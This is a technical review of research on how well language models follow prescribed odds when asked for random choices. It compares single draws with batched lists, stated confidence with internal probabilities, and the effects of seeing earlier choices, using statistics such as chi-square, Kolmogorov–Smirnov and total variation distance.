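Reasoning can also make answers more varied. When Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3 for a random number from 1 to 100 with its reasoning switched off, the model answered 42 every time. With reasoning on, its answers were still biased but more varied. This is compatible with reasoning making answers less varied when the odds are unequal, because the model can compare the odds and settle on the more likely option, so different traces lead to the same answer. Comparing the odds of 100 equally likely numbers doesn't favor any of them, and small differences between traces can then lead to different numbers.

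### Larger sets of outcomes

When a model picks from ten digits or a continuous range of numbers, comparing one share with one target measures only part of the error, so researchers use goodness-of-fit tests. Like the exact binomial test, these give a p-value, but they measure the distance from the target in different ways.

For a list of separate outcomes such as the digits 0 to 9, the usual choice is the chi-square test. It compares the observed count of each outcome, O, with the expected count, E:

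chi-square = sum over outcomes of (O − E)²/E

With 1,024 draws, each digit should appear about 102 times. If a model answers 7 in 300 of the draws and spreads the rest evenly over the other digits, the statistic is about 424. For a perfect sampler, it averages 9 and exceeds 21.7 only 1% of the time. The test detects wrong shares but ignores the order of the draws, so a program that repeated the digits from 0 to 9 in sequence would pass even though its next digit is predictable. Drawing each digit in a separate conversation avoids that problem.

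For continuous distributions, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of the sample at or below each value with the share that should be there, and reports the largest difference. If a model is told to draw uniformly between 0 and 1 and 80% of its numbers fall below 0.6, the difference at that point is 20 percentage points. With about 1,000 draws, the test detects differences of roughly four or five points. It detects numbers bunched in the wrong region more easily than errors in the extreme tails, where both cumulative shares are close to 0% or 100%.

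Gu and colleagues applied these tests to two Qwen3 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each call asked for one value, and the targets were an even spread of digits, an even spread between 0 and 1, and a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. All 12 combinations of model and target failed. The largest p-value, for Gemini 3.0 Pro on the bell curve, was about 2 × 10⁻⁴².

The p-value and sample size together determine the size of the difference. If the test used 1,024 draws, like the histograms published with it, the largest cumulative difference was about 22 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro on the bell curve and about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the range from 0 to 1. The tests therefore detected large departures from the targets rather than tiny flaws.

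*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) found a similar result in a broader test of 11 models on 15 distributions, from a 70/30 choice to heavy-tailed distributions that produce occasional huge values. The study sent each model 1,000 separate requests per distribution, each for exactly one random number. It used a chi-square test for discrete distributions and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for continuous ones, counting a p-value above 0.01 as a pass. Together, the models passed one of the 165 tests, while perfect samplers would pass about 163.

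The pass came from Llama 4 Scout, which was about two points off the target on the 70/30 choice. With 1,000 replies, any share of "1" replies between about 66% and 74% would pass. Zhao and colleagues tested no other odds for a two-way choice, so the result can't show whether the model followed the odds or just happens to prefer "1" about 70% of the time. Nemotron's accidental match at 90% shows that such coincidences occur.

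Six other models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, had distances of 0.31 or 0.32 on the same choice. A model that always answered 1 would have a distance of 0.30 from an exact 70/30 split, or 0.32 from a random reference sample that contained 68% ones. So the six models probably gave the more likely answer almost every time, as Foster's models did.

Zhao and colleagues also report the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the sampled values would have to move to match the target. Unlike the two tests, it accounts for how far apart the values are. For a choice between 0 and 1, it equals TV. On the standard bell curve, a model that always answered 0 would have a distance of 0.80. GPT-4o did best with 0.27, while Qwen3-32B and Llama 4 Scout had 0.82 and 0.83, slightly worse than always answering 0.

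The errors are different again when the random choice is part of a longer text. Zhao and colleagues had six models write 1,000 image descriptions each, one per call, with prescribed shares for the ethnicity of the person described: 57.5% White, 20.0% Hispanic, 12.6% Black, 6.5% Asian and 3.4% other. None of the models described a White person every time, as a maximiser would, for a TV of 0.425. GPT-4o described an Asian person in 33.5% of its texts and a Hispanic person in none, for a TV of 0.39. Qwen3-32B came much closer to the target, with a TV of 0.07 compared with a noise floor of about 0.02, but it still failed the chi-square test.

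The same prompts specified seven coat colours in equal shares, but Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green. It varied ethnicity much more, with a TV of about 0.24. So how well a model follows prescribed odds can depend on what it is choosing, even within one text.

### Does a single request invite the best answer?

A more charitable reading of these results is that a model told to pick J with probability 70% may treat the number as a sign of which letter the user prefers. Each conversation contains one request for one choice, and people who ask for a choice usually want a good one. A single answer of J is consistent with the instruction, so a user who sees only one reply has no grounds for complaint.

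That reading cannot explain all the failures. Nemotron's immediate answers favoured a letter with a prescribed probability of 1%, which is neither the best answer nor a faithful draw. The wording of the prompts also makes it fairly clear that the user wants a draw. Foster's instruction applies the probability to the act of choosing, and Gu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues ask the model to sample a value or generate a random number.

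Many of the traces indicate that the models understood the instruction. In most of their traces, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron state that they cannot randomise, which would be irrelevant if they had read the prompt as a request for the better letter. When Foster offered a random-number tool for the same task, all six models used it in at least 99% of their decisions and came close to the prescribed odds. This is strong but not conclusive evidence about how the models read the original prompt, because the offer of a tool may have suggested a random draw. GPT-6 Luna is the least certain case, since the summaries of its reasoning rarely mention a random device.

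Gu and colleagues also gave the model a reason to randomise. In their prompt, a security agent had to inspect one of four servers, A, B, C or D, and "each server should be selected with equal probability" so that an attacker could not exploit the pattern. Over 1,024 separate calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose C 70.0% of the time and B 29.7%, leaving about three inspections for A and D together. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash also rarely chose at least one of the servers, which they inspected in 3.4% and 0.1% of calls respectively.

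The charitable reading is more convincing when an instruction describes a whole set of replies. Zhao and colleagues asked six models for medical multiple-choice questions, one per call, and told them to distribute the correct answers evenly among A, B, C and D. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6% of the correct answers at C and 4.5% at A. A single question cannot have evenly distributed answers, so a model could follow the instruction only by inferring that there were other calls and choosing a position at random. Explicitly asking for a random position would have been a fairer test.

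Small changes in wording can affect a model's answers even when the prompt states the odds. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) examined biased coin flips in models such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3. According to Zhao and colleagues, who cite the paper, the answers depended heavily on the prompt's phrasing.

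## Do the odds a model states match the odds it samples?

A model that answers J every time when told to choose it 70% of the time can usually still state that J has a probability of 70%. Jang and colleagues call this gap the "KNOWS/DOES split", on the view that the model knows the odds but fails to act on them. Prescribed odds are a weak test of that view because the prompt already contains the figures. Factual questions are a harder test because the model has to produce its own confidence estimate.

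### Ten prompts for the same odds

Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o ten prompts for each of five target distributions: an even choice among the numbers 1 to 5, a fair coin flip, a 70/30 choice, and two uneven splits over five options (40/10/0/10/40 and 50/20/10/10/10). In eight of the prompts, they asked for a single draw, and they ran each of these 200 times per target at a temperature of 1. In the other two, they asked for the whole distribution in one reply, either as a list of 20 draws or as probabilities in JSON format.

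| What the prompt contained | Output | Mean TV |
|---|---|---|
| A plain request | One draw | 0.52 |
| A report of the model's earlier errors | One draw | 0.47 |
| An apology for unclear instructions, then the target again | One draw | 0.48 |
| The same errors, described as those of "the assistant" | One draw | 0.50 |
| A warning about collapsing onto one answer | One draw | 0.52 |
| 20 example draws that matched the target | One draw | 0.50 |
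| Instructions to imagine a draw silently, step by step | One draw | 0.43 |
| An algorithm for turning a random number into an answer | One draw | 0.48 |
| A request for 20 draws | List | 0.03 |
| A request for the probabilities | JSON | 0.03 |

A model that always gave the most likely answer would have a mean TV of 0.54 on these targets, so the plain request did barely better than no randomness at all. Ignoring the stated odds and picking evenly among the options would give 0.18, a lower mean TV than any of the eight requests for a draw achieved.

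Some of the prompts changed GPT-4o's answers without bringing them closer to the target overall. Imagining a draw step by step produced a 61/39 split on the fair coin, by far the best coin result of the eight prompts, but the same prompt still gave one answer every time on the 70/30 choice. The warning about collapse reduced the TV on the 70/30 choice from 0.30 to 0.125 but raised it from 0.60 to 0.78 on the 40/10/0/10/40 split. Always choosing one of the two 40% options would give a TV of only 0.60, so the warning must have shifted GPT-4o's answers towards options that should be rare or absent.

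The algorithm prompt told GPT-4o to work out the cumulative probabilities, make up a number between 0 and 1, and give the option whose range contained that number. On the 70/30 choice, every number GPT-4o made up fell between 0.23 and 0.65. These were all below 0.70, so the algorithm selected the first option in all 200 replies. Foster's models may have failed in the same way when they imagined a draw in their reasoning. Better random numbers would not have been enough for every target, because GPT-4o often gave an answer that didn't match its number. The two matched in only 37.5% of replies on the even choice from 1 to 5, and in only 20% on the 50/20/10/10/10 split.

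### What the two descriptions involve

For the JSON prompt, GPT-4o wrote the probabilities once, at temperature 0, and the software library NumPy made the 200 draws. Even if the probabilities were exact, chance would produce a mean TV of about 0.04 over these targets, so the measured 0.03 shows no detectable error in them. The result doesn't measure GPT-4o's own ability to draw at random, because NumPy supplied all the randomness.

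GPT-4o seems to have built these lists by counting, although they look like random draws. Across its ten lists for the even choice from 1 to 5, each number appeared exactly 40 times in 200 entries, which would happen with a perfect sampler about once in 28,000 attempts. The order of the entries was also nearly identical from one list to the next, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97 on every target. For the fair coin, the lists tended to alternate between heads and tails. For the 50/20/10/10/10 split, GPT-4o grouped repeated values together until the shares matched the target.

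Jang and colleagues then shortened the lists, using four of the five targets and 40 lists of each length. The mean TV was 0.03 for lists of 20, 0.09 for lists of five and 0.15 for lists of two. For lists of one it was 0.46, about as bad as an ordinary request for a draw. Asking for a list therefore helps only when the model can divide more than one draw among the options in the same reply.

Five other models showed the same contrast between lists and single draws:

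| Model | One draw per call, mean TV | List of 20, mean TV |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.00 |

The lists were accurate on every target for every model, with a TV of at most 0.05. Single draws had a TV above 0.20 in 21 of 25 cases, but the size of the error varied. GPT-5.4, for example, came within 0.13 of the target on the 70/30 choice. These replications extend the finding that models can write a list with the right shares, but they don't test the seven single-draw prompts other than the plain request, or the JSON description.

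When a prompt contains "70%" and "30%", a model that describes the odds correctly may only be repeating those figures. Writing a list of 20 adds some arithmetic, since 70% of 20 is 14, but the model still doesn't need odds of its own. A better test leaves the odds out of the prompt. When GPT-4o estimated how people had answered 100 survey questions, its descriptions had a mean TV of 0.22 from the real results, compared with 0.46 for answers it gave one at a time as 100 fictional respondents. It couldn't have copied its estimates from the prompt, so it must have drawn on something it had learned. This comparison is looser than the ten-prompt one, however, because a question about a whole population differs from 100 questions about individuals.

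### A coin that should almost never land on heads

A model's internal probabilities can themselves be badly wrong. Arabi and colleagues told a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, that a coin lands on heads with probability 0.005 and on tails with probability 0.995, and asked for the result of one flip. The model gave heads an internal probability of 67.8%.

The TV is 0.673. Under the prescribed odds, tails should lead heads by 5.29 nats, but heads led by 0.74, so no temperature could bring heads below 50%. The small model was also far too random on this coin, which is the opposite of GPT-4o's usual error. Answering tails every time would have produced a TV of only 0.005.

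Arabi and colleagues used separate prompts to check whether the model could identify the distributions. In five of six common families, it gave the right family and parameters for 90% to 100% of the targets, but its draws for those five had a median excess TV between 0.37 and 0.82. At first sight, this looks like the same gap as in GPT-4o.

The identification test was easy, though. For the coin, the model only had to state the probability of each outcome. For a geometric distribution, which counts the trials up to the first success, the prompt described repeated trials that each succeed with a probability of, say, 0.551, and the model had to name the distribution and give its parameter. It had to recall the word "geometric", but it could copy the number from the prompt. Correct answers show that the model could recognise a distribution, but not that it could calculate the probability of a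 particular outcome.

The same model did much worse in a harder format, when Arabi and colleagues asked it to list five outcomes with their probabilities for 100 targets from five other families. The lists their software could read had a median TV of 0.71 from the target. Direct draws on the same targets had a median excess TV of 0.59, so the probabilities the model wrote down were no better than its draws. With one version of the prompt, the lists for 46 targets gave every outcome a probability of zero, and the lists for another 14 named only impossible outcomes.

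Some of that error comes from the format, because five outcomes cannot cover a distribution that spreads over many more. The distribution families were also less familiar than most of those in the identification test. Still, the result shows that some ways of stating the odds are much harder than others. A model can name a distribution and repeat its parameter without being able to write out the resulting probabilities.

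Larger models did not draw better on these 100 targets. Two Qwen2.5 assistants and two Llama 3 assistants, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, had median excess TVs of 0.63 to 0.72. Arabi and colleagues did not report how well these models wrote out the probabilities, but they note that other researchers found that writing out probabilities helped bigger models more. The poor lists of probabilities may therefore be a weakness of very small models, which would fit GPT-4o's success with JSON.

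### Coins, dice and a diagnosis

The odds of a coin flip or a die roll are well known, so a prompt can leave them out. *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) used ten prompts of this kind, including requests for a die roll, a playing card and a Shakespeare play. It compared the probability that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat gave each answer's tokens with the correct probability. A second version of each prompt added a word such as "fair" or "randomly". The table shows five of the results for GPT-4.1.

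| Request | Correct probability | Plain prompt | Prompt that specifies fairness or randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Die roll | 16.7% | 96% | 92.4% |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 33.3% | 52% | 50% |
| Playing card | 1.9% | 40% | 13% |
| Shakespeare play | 2.6% | 66% | 20% |

GPT-4.1 always assigned its answer more than the correct probability. The extra wording helped most when there were many options and hardly at all for the coin. In follow-up chats, GPT-4.1 described the right distributions for requests like these, which it could not have done by copying. However, Toney-Wails and Wails only give examples of these chats and don't report how many descriptions were right or wrong.

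The study collected only five replies per prompt, so its token probabilities are more informative than its answer counts. For DeepSeek-Chat, however, the recorded probabilities may not be the ones that determined the answers. The model rolled a 4 in all ten replies about the die, although the average probability of its answers was only 0.30 with the plain prompt and 0.59 with the word "fair". Sampling from those probabilities would produce ten 4s in a row less than once in 5,000 attempts.

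Researchers have contrasted stated and internal odds since at least 2024, when *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, by Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, compared a model's answers to multiple-choice questions about probability with the internal probabilities it gave to the next word of a text about the same situation. A later revision applies the method to ten open-weight models that were current in late 2025.

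One case concerns Sam, a hospital worker. The prompt gives the rates of burnout, anxiety and depression for staff who work in surgical wards and for staff who don't, and says that 18% work in surgical wards. It doesn't say where Sam works. The anxiety rate is 13% for surgical staff and 10% for the rest, so Sam's probability of anxiety is 0.18 × 13% + 0.82 × 10%, or about 10.5%. The same calculation gives 14.6% for burnout. When Llama 3.3 70B had to choose Sam's probability of anxiety from five options, it assigned an internal probability of 99.96% to the correct option, 11%.

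Mondal and colleagues next had the model complete a reply naming Sam's most likely condition. It gave anxiety a probability of 99.08%, although burnout is more likely. The model then wrote the correct figures for both conditions but still concluded that anxiety was the most likely.

A model can therefore write a correct figure and still make a choice that doesn't match it, even in the same reply. But the completion was harder than the multiple-choice question, because it needed three calculations and a comparison before the model had written anything down, while the multiple-choice question needed only one calculation. The completion also asked for the most likely condition, so a perfect model would have answered "burnout" every time. The case shows that the model failed to use the odds in a judgement, but it doesn't test random choice.

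The same pattern appeared in simpler scenarios when the model had to use extra information. Most models completed a plain coin-flip text with the most likely outcome. When a text about dice revealed part of the result, such as that it was greater than 3, the models often favoured an unlikely outcome, though they usually answered the matching multiple-choice question correctly. When the clues left only one possible result, every model completed the text correctly.

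### Stated confidence about facts

A factual question gives the model no odds to repeat. On such questions, Wang and colleagues found that an answer's frequency across samples was usually better calibrated than the model's stated confidence.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with internal probability in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and read the internal probability of the option each model chose. They used a separate set of 1,000 questions to fit a temperature that improved the calibration of these probabilities.

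In a separate prompt, each model received the question, the options and its own answer, and rated its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain", with each step covering 10 percentage points. The stated ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the internal probabilities did. A fitted temperature cannot account for this difference, because it rescales the internal probabilities without changing their order.

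However, the ratings contained information that the internal probabilities did not. In all four models, they helped predict whether the model would later decline to answer, after accounting for the internal probability. If a model had an internal probability of 60% on each of two questions but stated a higher confidence on one, it would be more likely to decline the other. This fits the account in which a stated figure reflects a broader evaluation of the answer, though here that evaluation predicted accuracy less well than the internal probability did.

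The order of the options also affects the comparison. Kumaran and colleagues ran GPT-4o 20 times on each question with the options in different positions, and report that its accuracy and confidence both varied with the order. A rating scale adds a smaller distortion. If a model's internal probability is 61% and it picks the 60–70% step, an analyst who uses the midpoint, 65%, will record a four-point difference even though the rating is consistent with the probability. Kim and Kang's warning about the preceding text also applies, because the rating prompt contains the model's answer and the original prompt does not.

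### From confidence to declining an answer

Kumaran and colleagues next gave the models the same questions with a fifth option, which let them decline to answer. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did, and advised the models to be safe. To describe the models' decisions, the researchers fitted a logistic curve:

P(decline) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁ × confidence + b₂ × difficulty)))

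Confidence here is the figure from the first test, which had no fifth option, and difficulty is based on the share of GPT-4o's 20 runs that were correct. Leaving difficulty aside, suppose b₀ is 4 and b₁ is −10. The model would then decline 88% of the questions on which its confidence is 20%, 50% of those at 40%, and 12% of those at 60%. The threshold is the confidence at which the model is equally likely to decline or answer, which is 40% in this example.

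Confidence predicted whether a model declined to answer about ten times as strongly as the other factors the researchers tested, including the question's topic, its wording and how easily outside sources could answer it. Because something else could explain this correlation by affecting both confidence and the decision to decline, the researchers changed the confidence signal directly in Gemma 3.

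They recorded the model's internal activity on 25 questions it answered correctly with high confidence and 25 it answered correctly with low confidence, then computed the average difference between the two groups. The model declined new questions less often when they added this difference to its activity and more often when they subtracted it. This technique, called activation steering, changes a model's internal state without changing the prompt or the weights.

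The experiment gives causal evidence, but the direction that the researchers added reflects both the model's confidence and how strongly it leaned towards declining. The direction was the difference between two groups, which they chose by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in declining. These averaged 64% and 12% in the high-confidence group, and 29% and 27% in the low-confidence group. Adding the direction could therefore reduce refusals just by making the model lean less towards declining. A further analysis attributed most of the effect to probability moving from the fifth option to the real answers. Gemma 3 always chose its most likely token in these tests, so that explanation comes close to restating the result.

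Even so, the steering and the earlier predictions both suggest that internal confidence can influence what a model does without the model stating that confidence. With greedy decoding, Gemma 3 would make the same decision every time it saw the same question, so it isn't choosing at random in proportion to its confidence. The gradual slope of the logistic curve comes from differences between questions.

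### Does the model know the odds but fail to use them?

GPT-4o does use the odds it is given when it chooses. When Jang and colleagues told it to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, it answered A in all 200 calls, and after they swapped the probabilities, it answered B in all 200. When the odds were 50% each for 1 and 5 and zero for the numbers between, it avoided those numbers but answered 1 every time.

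The logits support this. GPT-4o's logit gap was 6.5 nats when the prompt gave no odds and 14.75 nats when it gave 70/30 odds, so stating the odds strengthened the model's preference for the likelier option.

Another explanation is that models have learned to state odds much better than to sample from them. If a prompt says that A has a probability of 70%, the only correct continuation of "the probability of A is" is "70%", and a model should give that figure a probability near 100%. To sample correctly, the model must instead give A a probability of 70% and B a probability of 30%. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one output can therefore state the odds perfectly but sample badly. Such a model can also pick the most likely option, or decline a question when its confidence is below a threshold, because each of those tasks has one right output too.

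On this account, a model's accurate description of a distribution is not evidence that it has a hidden ability to draw from it. The results for short lists fit this account well, because GPT-4o was no longer accurate once the list was too short to show the shares. The results for the small Qwen model also fit well, because it could name a distribution but could not tabulate it or draw from it. If the model had the full odds and failed only at drawing, its tables should have been accurate.

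The survey results are harder to interpret. GPT-4o's descriptions were more accurate than its pooled answers even on the 25 questions it described worst, and the errors of the two methods were practically uncorrelated across all 100 questions (0.008). Separate processes would produce that result, but so could a shared estimate, because when the answers concentrate on one option, they no longer show how good the underlying estimate was.

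Two of the studies suggest that the wording of the task matters more than any general inability to spread probability evenly. Mondal and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B continue a short text about a fair die, which stopped just before the number it landed on, and the model's internal probabilities were nearly equal for all six faces. When Jang and colleagues told the same model to choose evenly among the numbers 1 to 5, it gave the same number in about 94% of calls. The prompts and the number of options differ, so this is not a controlled test.

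## What changes when a model can see its earlier choices?

A model that can see its earlier choices can compensate for them. If it should answer heads half the time and its last answer was heads, it can choose tails next to even out the count. It can't do this in a fresh conversation because it can't see its last answer. Compensating often corrects the totals, but it makes each choice depend on the ones before it.

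Two sequences of ten coin flips show why the totals are not enough:

- H T H T H T H T H T
- H H T H T T T H H T

Both sequences contain five heads in ten flips, so both have a total variation (TV) distance of 0 from a fair coin. But anyone who has seen the first few flips of the alternating sequence can guess the rest.

The switching rate is the share of consecutive pairs in which the choice changes. It is 9 out of 9 in the alternating sequence and 5 out of 9 in the irregular one. If one of two options has probability p, independent draws switch with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 50% for a fair coin and 44% when the probabilities are one third and two thirds.

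Autocorrelation is the correlation between a sequence and a copy of itself shifted by a number of places, called the lag. If heads is +1, tails is −1 and the sequence has equal numbers of both, the autocorrelation is the average product of flips separated by the lag. The alternating sequence has an autocorrelation of −1 at lag 1 and +1 at lag 2. The irregular one has −0.11 at lag 1, well within the range that chance produces in ten flips. With two equally common options, the autocorrelation at lag 1 is 1 minus twice the switching rate.

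A single sequence of ten flips proves little, because a fair coin produces each of the 1,024 possible sequences equally often. Over many sequences, though, the number of heads should vary. A fair coin gives exactly five heads in only 25% of sequences, and three or fewer, or seven or more, in 34%.

### Several choices in one reply

When each call asked for one answer, Yang and Zhang found a step: the share of answers that were "1" jumped when its prescribed probability passed 50%. They then asked for two, three or ten independent answers in the same reply. The first answer still followed the step, but the second followed a zigzag. It was nearly always 1 when the prescribed probability of 1 was 49%, and nearly always 0 when that probability was just above 50%. Yang and Zhang interpret this as an attempt to compensate for the first answer.

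A rounding rule with no randomness reproduces the zigzag, though Yang and Zhang do not test it. Under this rule, the model always gives the answer that brings the running count of 1s closest to its target. If the prescribed probability of a 1 is 49%, the first answer is 0. The target for two answers is 0.98, so the second answer is 1. At 51%, the first answer is 1 and the target for two answers is 1.02, so the second is 0. For the third answer, the rule predicts two drops as the prescribed probability rises, at 25% and 75%, and Yang and Zhang also found two drops.

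The rule even explains why the average answer came closer to the prescribed odds in longer replies. On their scale, a perfect sampler scores 0 and a perfect step scores 1. A model that followed the rounding rule would score 1 divided by the number of answers:

| Answers per reply | Score of Gemini 2.5 Pro's average answer | Score of the rounding rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.501 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.246 | 0.33 |
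| 10 | 0.138 | 0.10 |

An improving average is therefore no evidence that the model has begun to choose at random.

The number of 1s per reply also differed from what independent draws would produce. Yang and Zhang collected 1,000 replies from each of five models, with ten answers per reply and the probability of "1" set at 15%. Independent draws would produce exactly one 1 in 35% of replies and none in 20%. Most of the models gave exactly one 1 in far more than 35% of replies, but Qwen 3 gave none in 98.8%.

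Keeping only the last answer doesn't solve the problem, because even the ninth and tenth answers were far from the prescribed odds. Picking one answer at random from each reply can also fail, because the average share of 1s can be wrong. If a model always writes one 1 in ten answers, a random pick will return 1 in 10% of cases instead of 15%. Yang and Zhang doubt this method because the totals vary too little, but a random pick returns 1 as often as the average share of 1s, however little the totals vary. The pick also needs an outside source of randomness, which could have been used to make the original choice.

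### A record of ten choices

Foster tested the same idea across separate calls. Each model made ten decisions in a row under the same prescribed odds, and the prompt listed its previous choices in order. In a control, the models faced the same decisions without that list. All six models reasoned before answering.

With even odds, the record brought five of the six models close to 50%. The table gives the share of the letter that the instruction named first:

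| Model | Without the record | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 74% | 50% |
| Qwen3.8 | 66% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 63% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 94% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37% | 49% |
| Nemotron | 88% | 65% |

The first five models reached these shares by switching letters between consecutive decisions 80% to 99% of the time, which corresponds to a lag-1 autocorrelation of about −0.6 to −0.98. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences and 46 of Qwen3.8's contained exactly five of each letter, whereas independent draws would produce about 12 such sequences in 48.

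Nemotron switched its choice between consecutive decisions 41% of the time, close to the 45% expected from independent draws at its own 65/35 split. But its sequences were more uneven than such draws would typically produce. It chose the named letter eight or nine times in 26 of 48 sequences, about twice as many sequences as expected.

The models differed more when the odds were unequal, which simple alternation cannproduce. Foster found that Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 kept each letter's count close to its expected share. When the named letter had a probability of one third, it appeared exactly three times in ten choices in 44 of Gemma 4's 48 sequences and 41 of Qwen3.8's. Independent draws would produce that count in only about 12 of 48. Both models almost never chose the less likely letter first in a sequence.

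The models fell short of their quotas at other odds. Across all the unequal splits, Gemma 4 chose the less likely letter 361 times, while a perfect sampler would choose it about 666 times. Even a model that rounded every quota down to a whole number of choices out of ten (zero, one, two or three) would have chosen it 576 times.

The other four models stayed close to maximising. Claude Haiku 5.5 chose the less likely letter 5 times in 960 decisions, Gemini 17 times and GPT-6 Luna 25 times, whereas about 166 were expected. Seeing a long run of the likelier letter was not enough to make them choose the other one.

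*B-score* (2025) reports a similar correction in ordinary conversation. GPT-4o strongly favoured one answer when asked in separate conversations to choose randomly among four options, but chose each about equally often when it could see its previous answers. A model that went through the four options in turn would also produce equal shares, so this result does not show that GPT-4o's choices were independent.

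### The whole record or only the last choice

How much of its history the model sees also affects its choices. Gu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro draw digits from 0 to 9 one at a time, showing it either all its previous draws or only the latest. When it saw all of them, it chose the ten digits fairly evenly. When it saw only the latest, it was strongly biased and tended to switch between 7 and either 1 or 2. The autocorrelation of its draws changed sign at every lag, as in the alternating coin sequence.

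This makes sense if the model is balancing how often each digit appears, because a full record shows which digits have appeared too rarely, while the last digit shows only which one to avoid.

The full record had a weaker side effect. Autocorrelation was slightly negative at lags from one to about ten, because the model tended to move away from recent values. Dealing ten numbered cards without replacement has a similar effect, with a correlation of −1/9 between any two cards. Gu and colleagues also found that the full record did not produce accurate draws from a bell curve, which has no short list of values to keep track of.

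They then asked for 1,024 digits in a single reply. Each digit's overall share was sometimes reasonably accurate, but the models often wrote the wrong number of digits, and some sequences repeated every ten digits. Across repeated batches, the first and second digits did not follow the target distribution, so a user who needed one draw could not rely on the first digit.

### How models continue a binary sequence

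Research on older models had already found that they avoid long runs. In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models for long sequences of weighted coin flips. They collected 200 sequences at each specified probability and analysed the first 50 flips of each sequence. For GPT-4 and text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, the average share of tails roughly matched the specified probability, but the share varied too little from one sequence to the next.

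The sequences also had too few long runs. In 50 flips of a fair coin, the longest run averages about six. People make the same mistake when they invent coin flips or expect tails after several heads, which psychologists call the gambler's fallacy. Bigelow and colleagues describe it with a model that has a short memory. If p is the prescribed probability of tails and m is the share of tails in the last few flips,

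probability of tails next = 2p − m

with results below 0 or above 1 set to 0 or 1. If p is 0.51 and four of the last five flips were tails, the probability of another tail is 1.02 − 0.80, or 22%. With a memory of five flips, this formula fitted the sequences from text-davinci-003 better than independent draws did, though the model also repeated some sequences of 20 flips more often than the formula predicts. When the prescribed probability was exactly 50%, most sequences simply alternated between heads and tails.

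Models also continue patterns in the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues gave a later GPT-3.5 model repeating sequences such as heads, tails, tails. At first its continuations looked random, but after enough repetitions it shifted sharply to copying the pattern. A record of earlier choices that happens to alternate could therefore lead to more alternation. Foster's even-odds test cannot distinguish this from compensation, because both lead to a switch.

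Token probabilities show how two tokens can appear about equally often in a sequence that isn't very random. Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026), in *FLIPS*, had 25 open-weight models write random sequences of two tokens, such as "car" and "sun". They counted the positions at which neither token was more than twice as likely as the other. Every position would qualify if the choices were independent fair flips, but for most token pairs, fewer than 25% did. At the remaining positions, the preceding text had made one token more than twice as likely as the other, so sampling added less randomness.

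The pair 0 and 1 was a partial exception. Its positions were more balanced, and its sequences passed 74% of a set of standard randomness tests on average, compared with 46% for other pairs. Richardeau and colleagues suggest that random strings of 0s and 1s are common in training text.

The patterns differ enough to identify which model produced them. From 32 sequences, a classifier picked the right combination of model, instructions and settings out of 237 candidates with 77% accuracy. Guessing would be right 0.4% of the time, and the classifier could do no better than that if the flips were independent and fair.

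### A thousand draws at once

Zhao and colleagues tested 11 models on 15 distributions, comparing 1,000 draws in a single reply with 1,000 separate requests. In a single reply, the median model passed one of the 15 tests, and GPT-4o did best with six. With separate requests, ten of the 11 models passed none.

On the 70/30 choice, the average distance from the target was about 0.07 in batches and 0.25 in separate requests. But Llama 4 Scout did worse in a batch, where its distance was 0.13, than in separate requests, where it passed with 0.02. Since the tests ignore order, even the models that passed may have written predictable sequences.

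Zhao and colleagues varied the number of draws from 50 to 2,000 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2. On the bell curve, the error in batches fell at first and then rose. They attribute this to two opposing effects, in which early draws help the model correct its mistakes but errors build up as the sequence grows. However, the error also rose gradually with separate requests, which share no context, so a growing sequence cannot be the whole explanation.

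### When a batch can replace separate draws

A batch is suitable when only the totals matter. A teacher who wants 20 quiz answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D can ask for all the positions at once and check that each letter appears five times. A quota is better here than independent draws, which would rarely give such an even split.

If the order matters, the teacher can shuffle the list with a random number generator. This removes patterns such as A, B, C, D, but the totals stay fixed. In a shuffled list of five heads and five tails, neighbouring flips differ 56% of the time instead of 50%, and anyone who has seen nine flips knows the tenth. A batch therefore cannot replace independent draws when an opponent can watch the choices or when a study depends on how much the totals vary.

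Batches can also distort relationships between answers. In *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data*, Robinson (2026) had two models answer survey questions as 2,000 people from 20 European countries, with either one or ten people per request. He compared the correlations between 171 pairs of answers, such as trust in two institutions, with those among real respondents. The average strength of these correlations was 0.19 in the human data. In Llama 3.3's answers, it was 0.36 with one person per request and 0.60 with ten. For Qwen3.8, it rose from 0.36 to 0.46.

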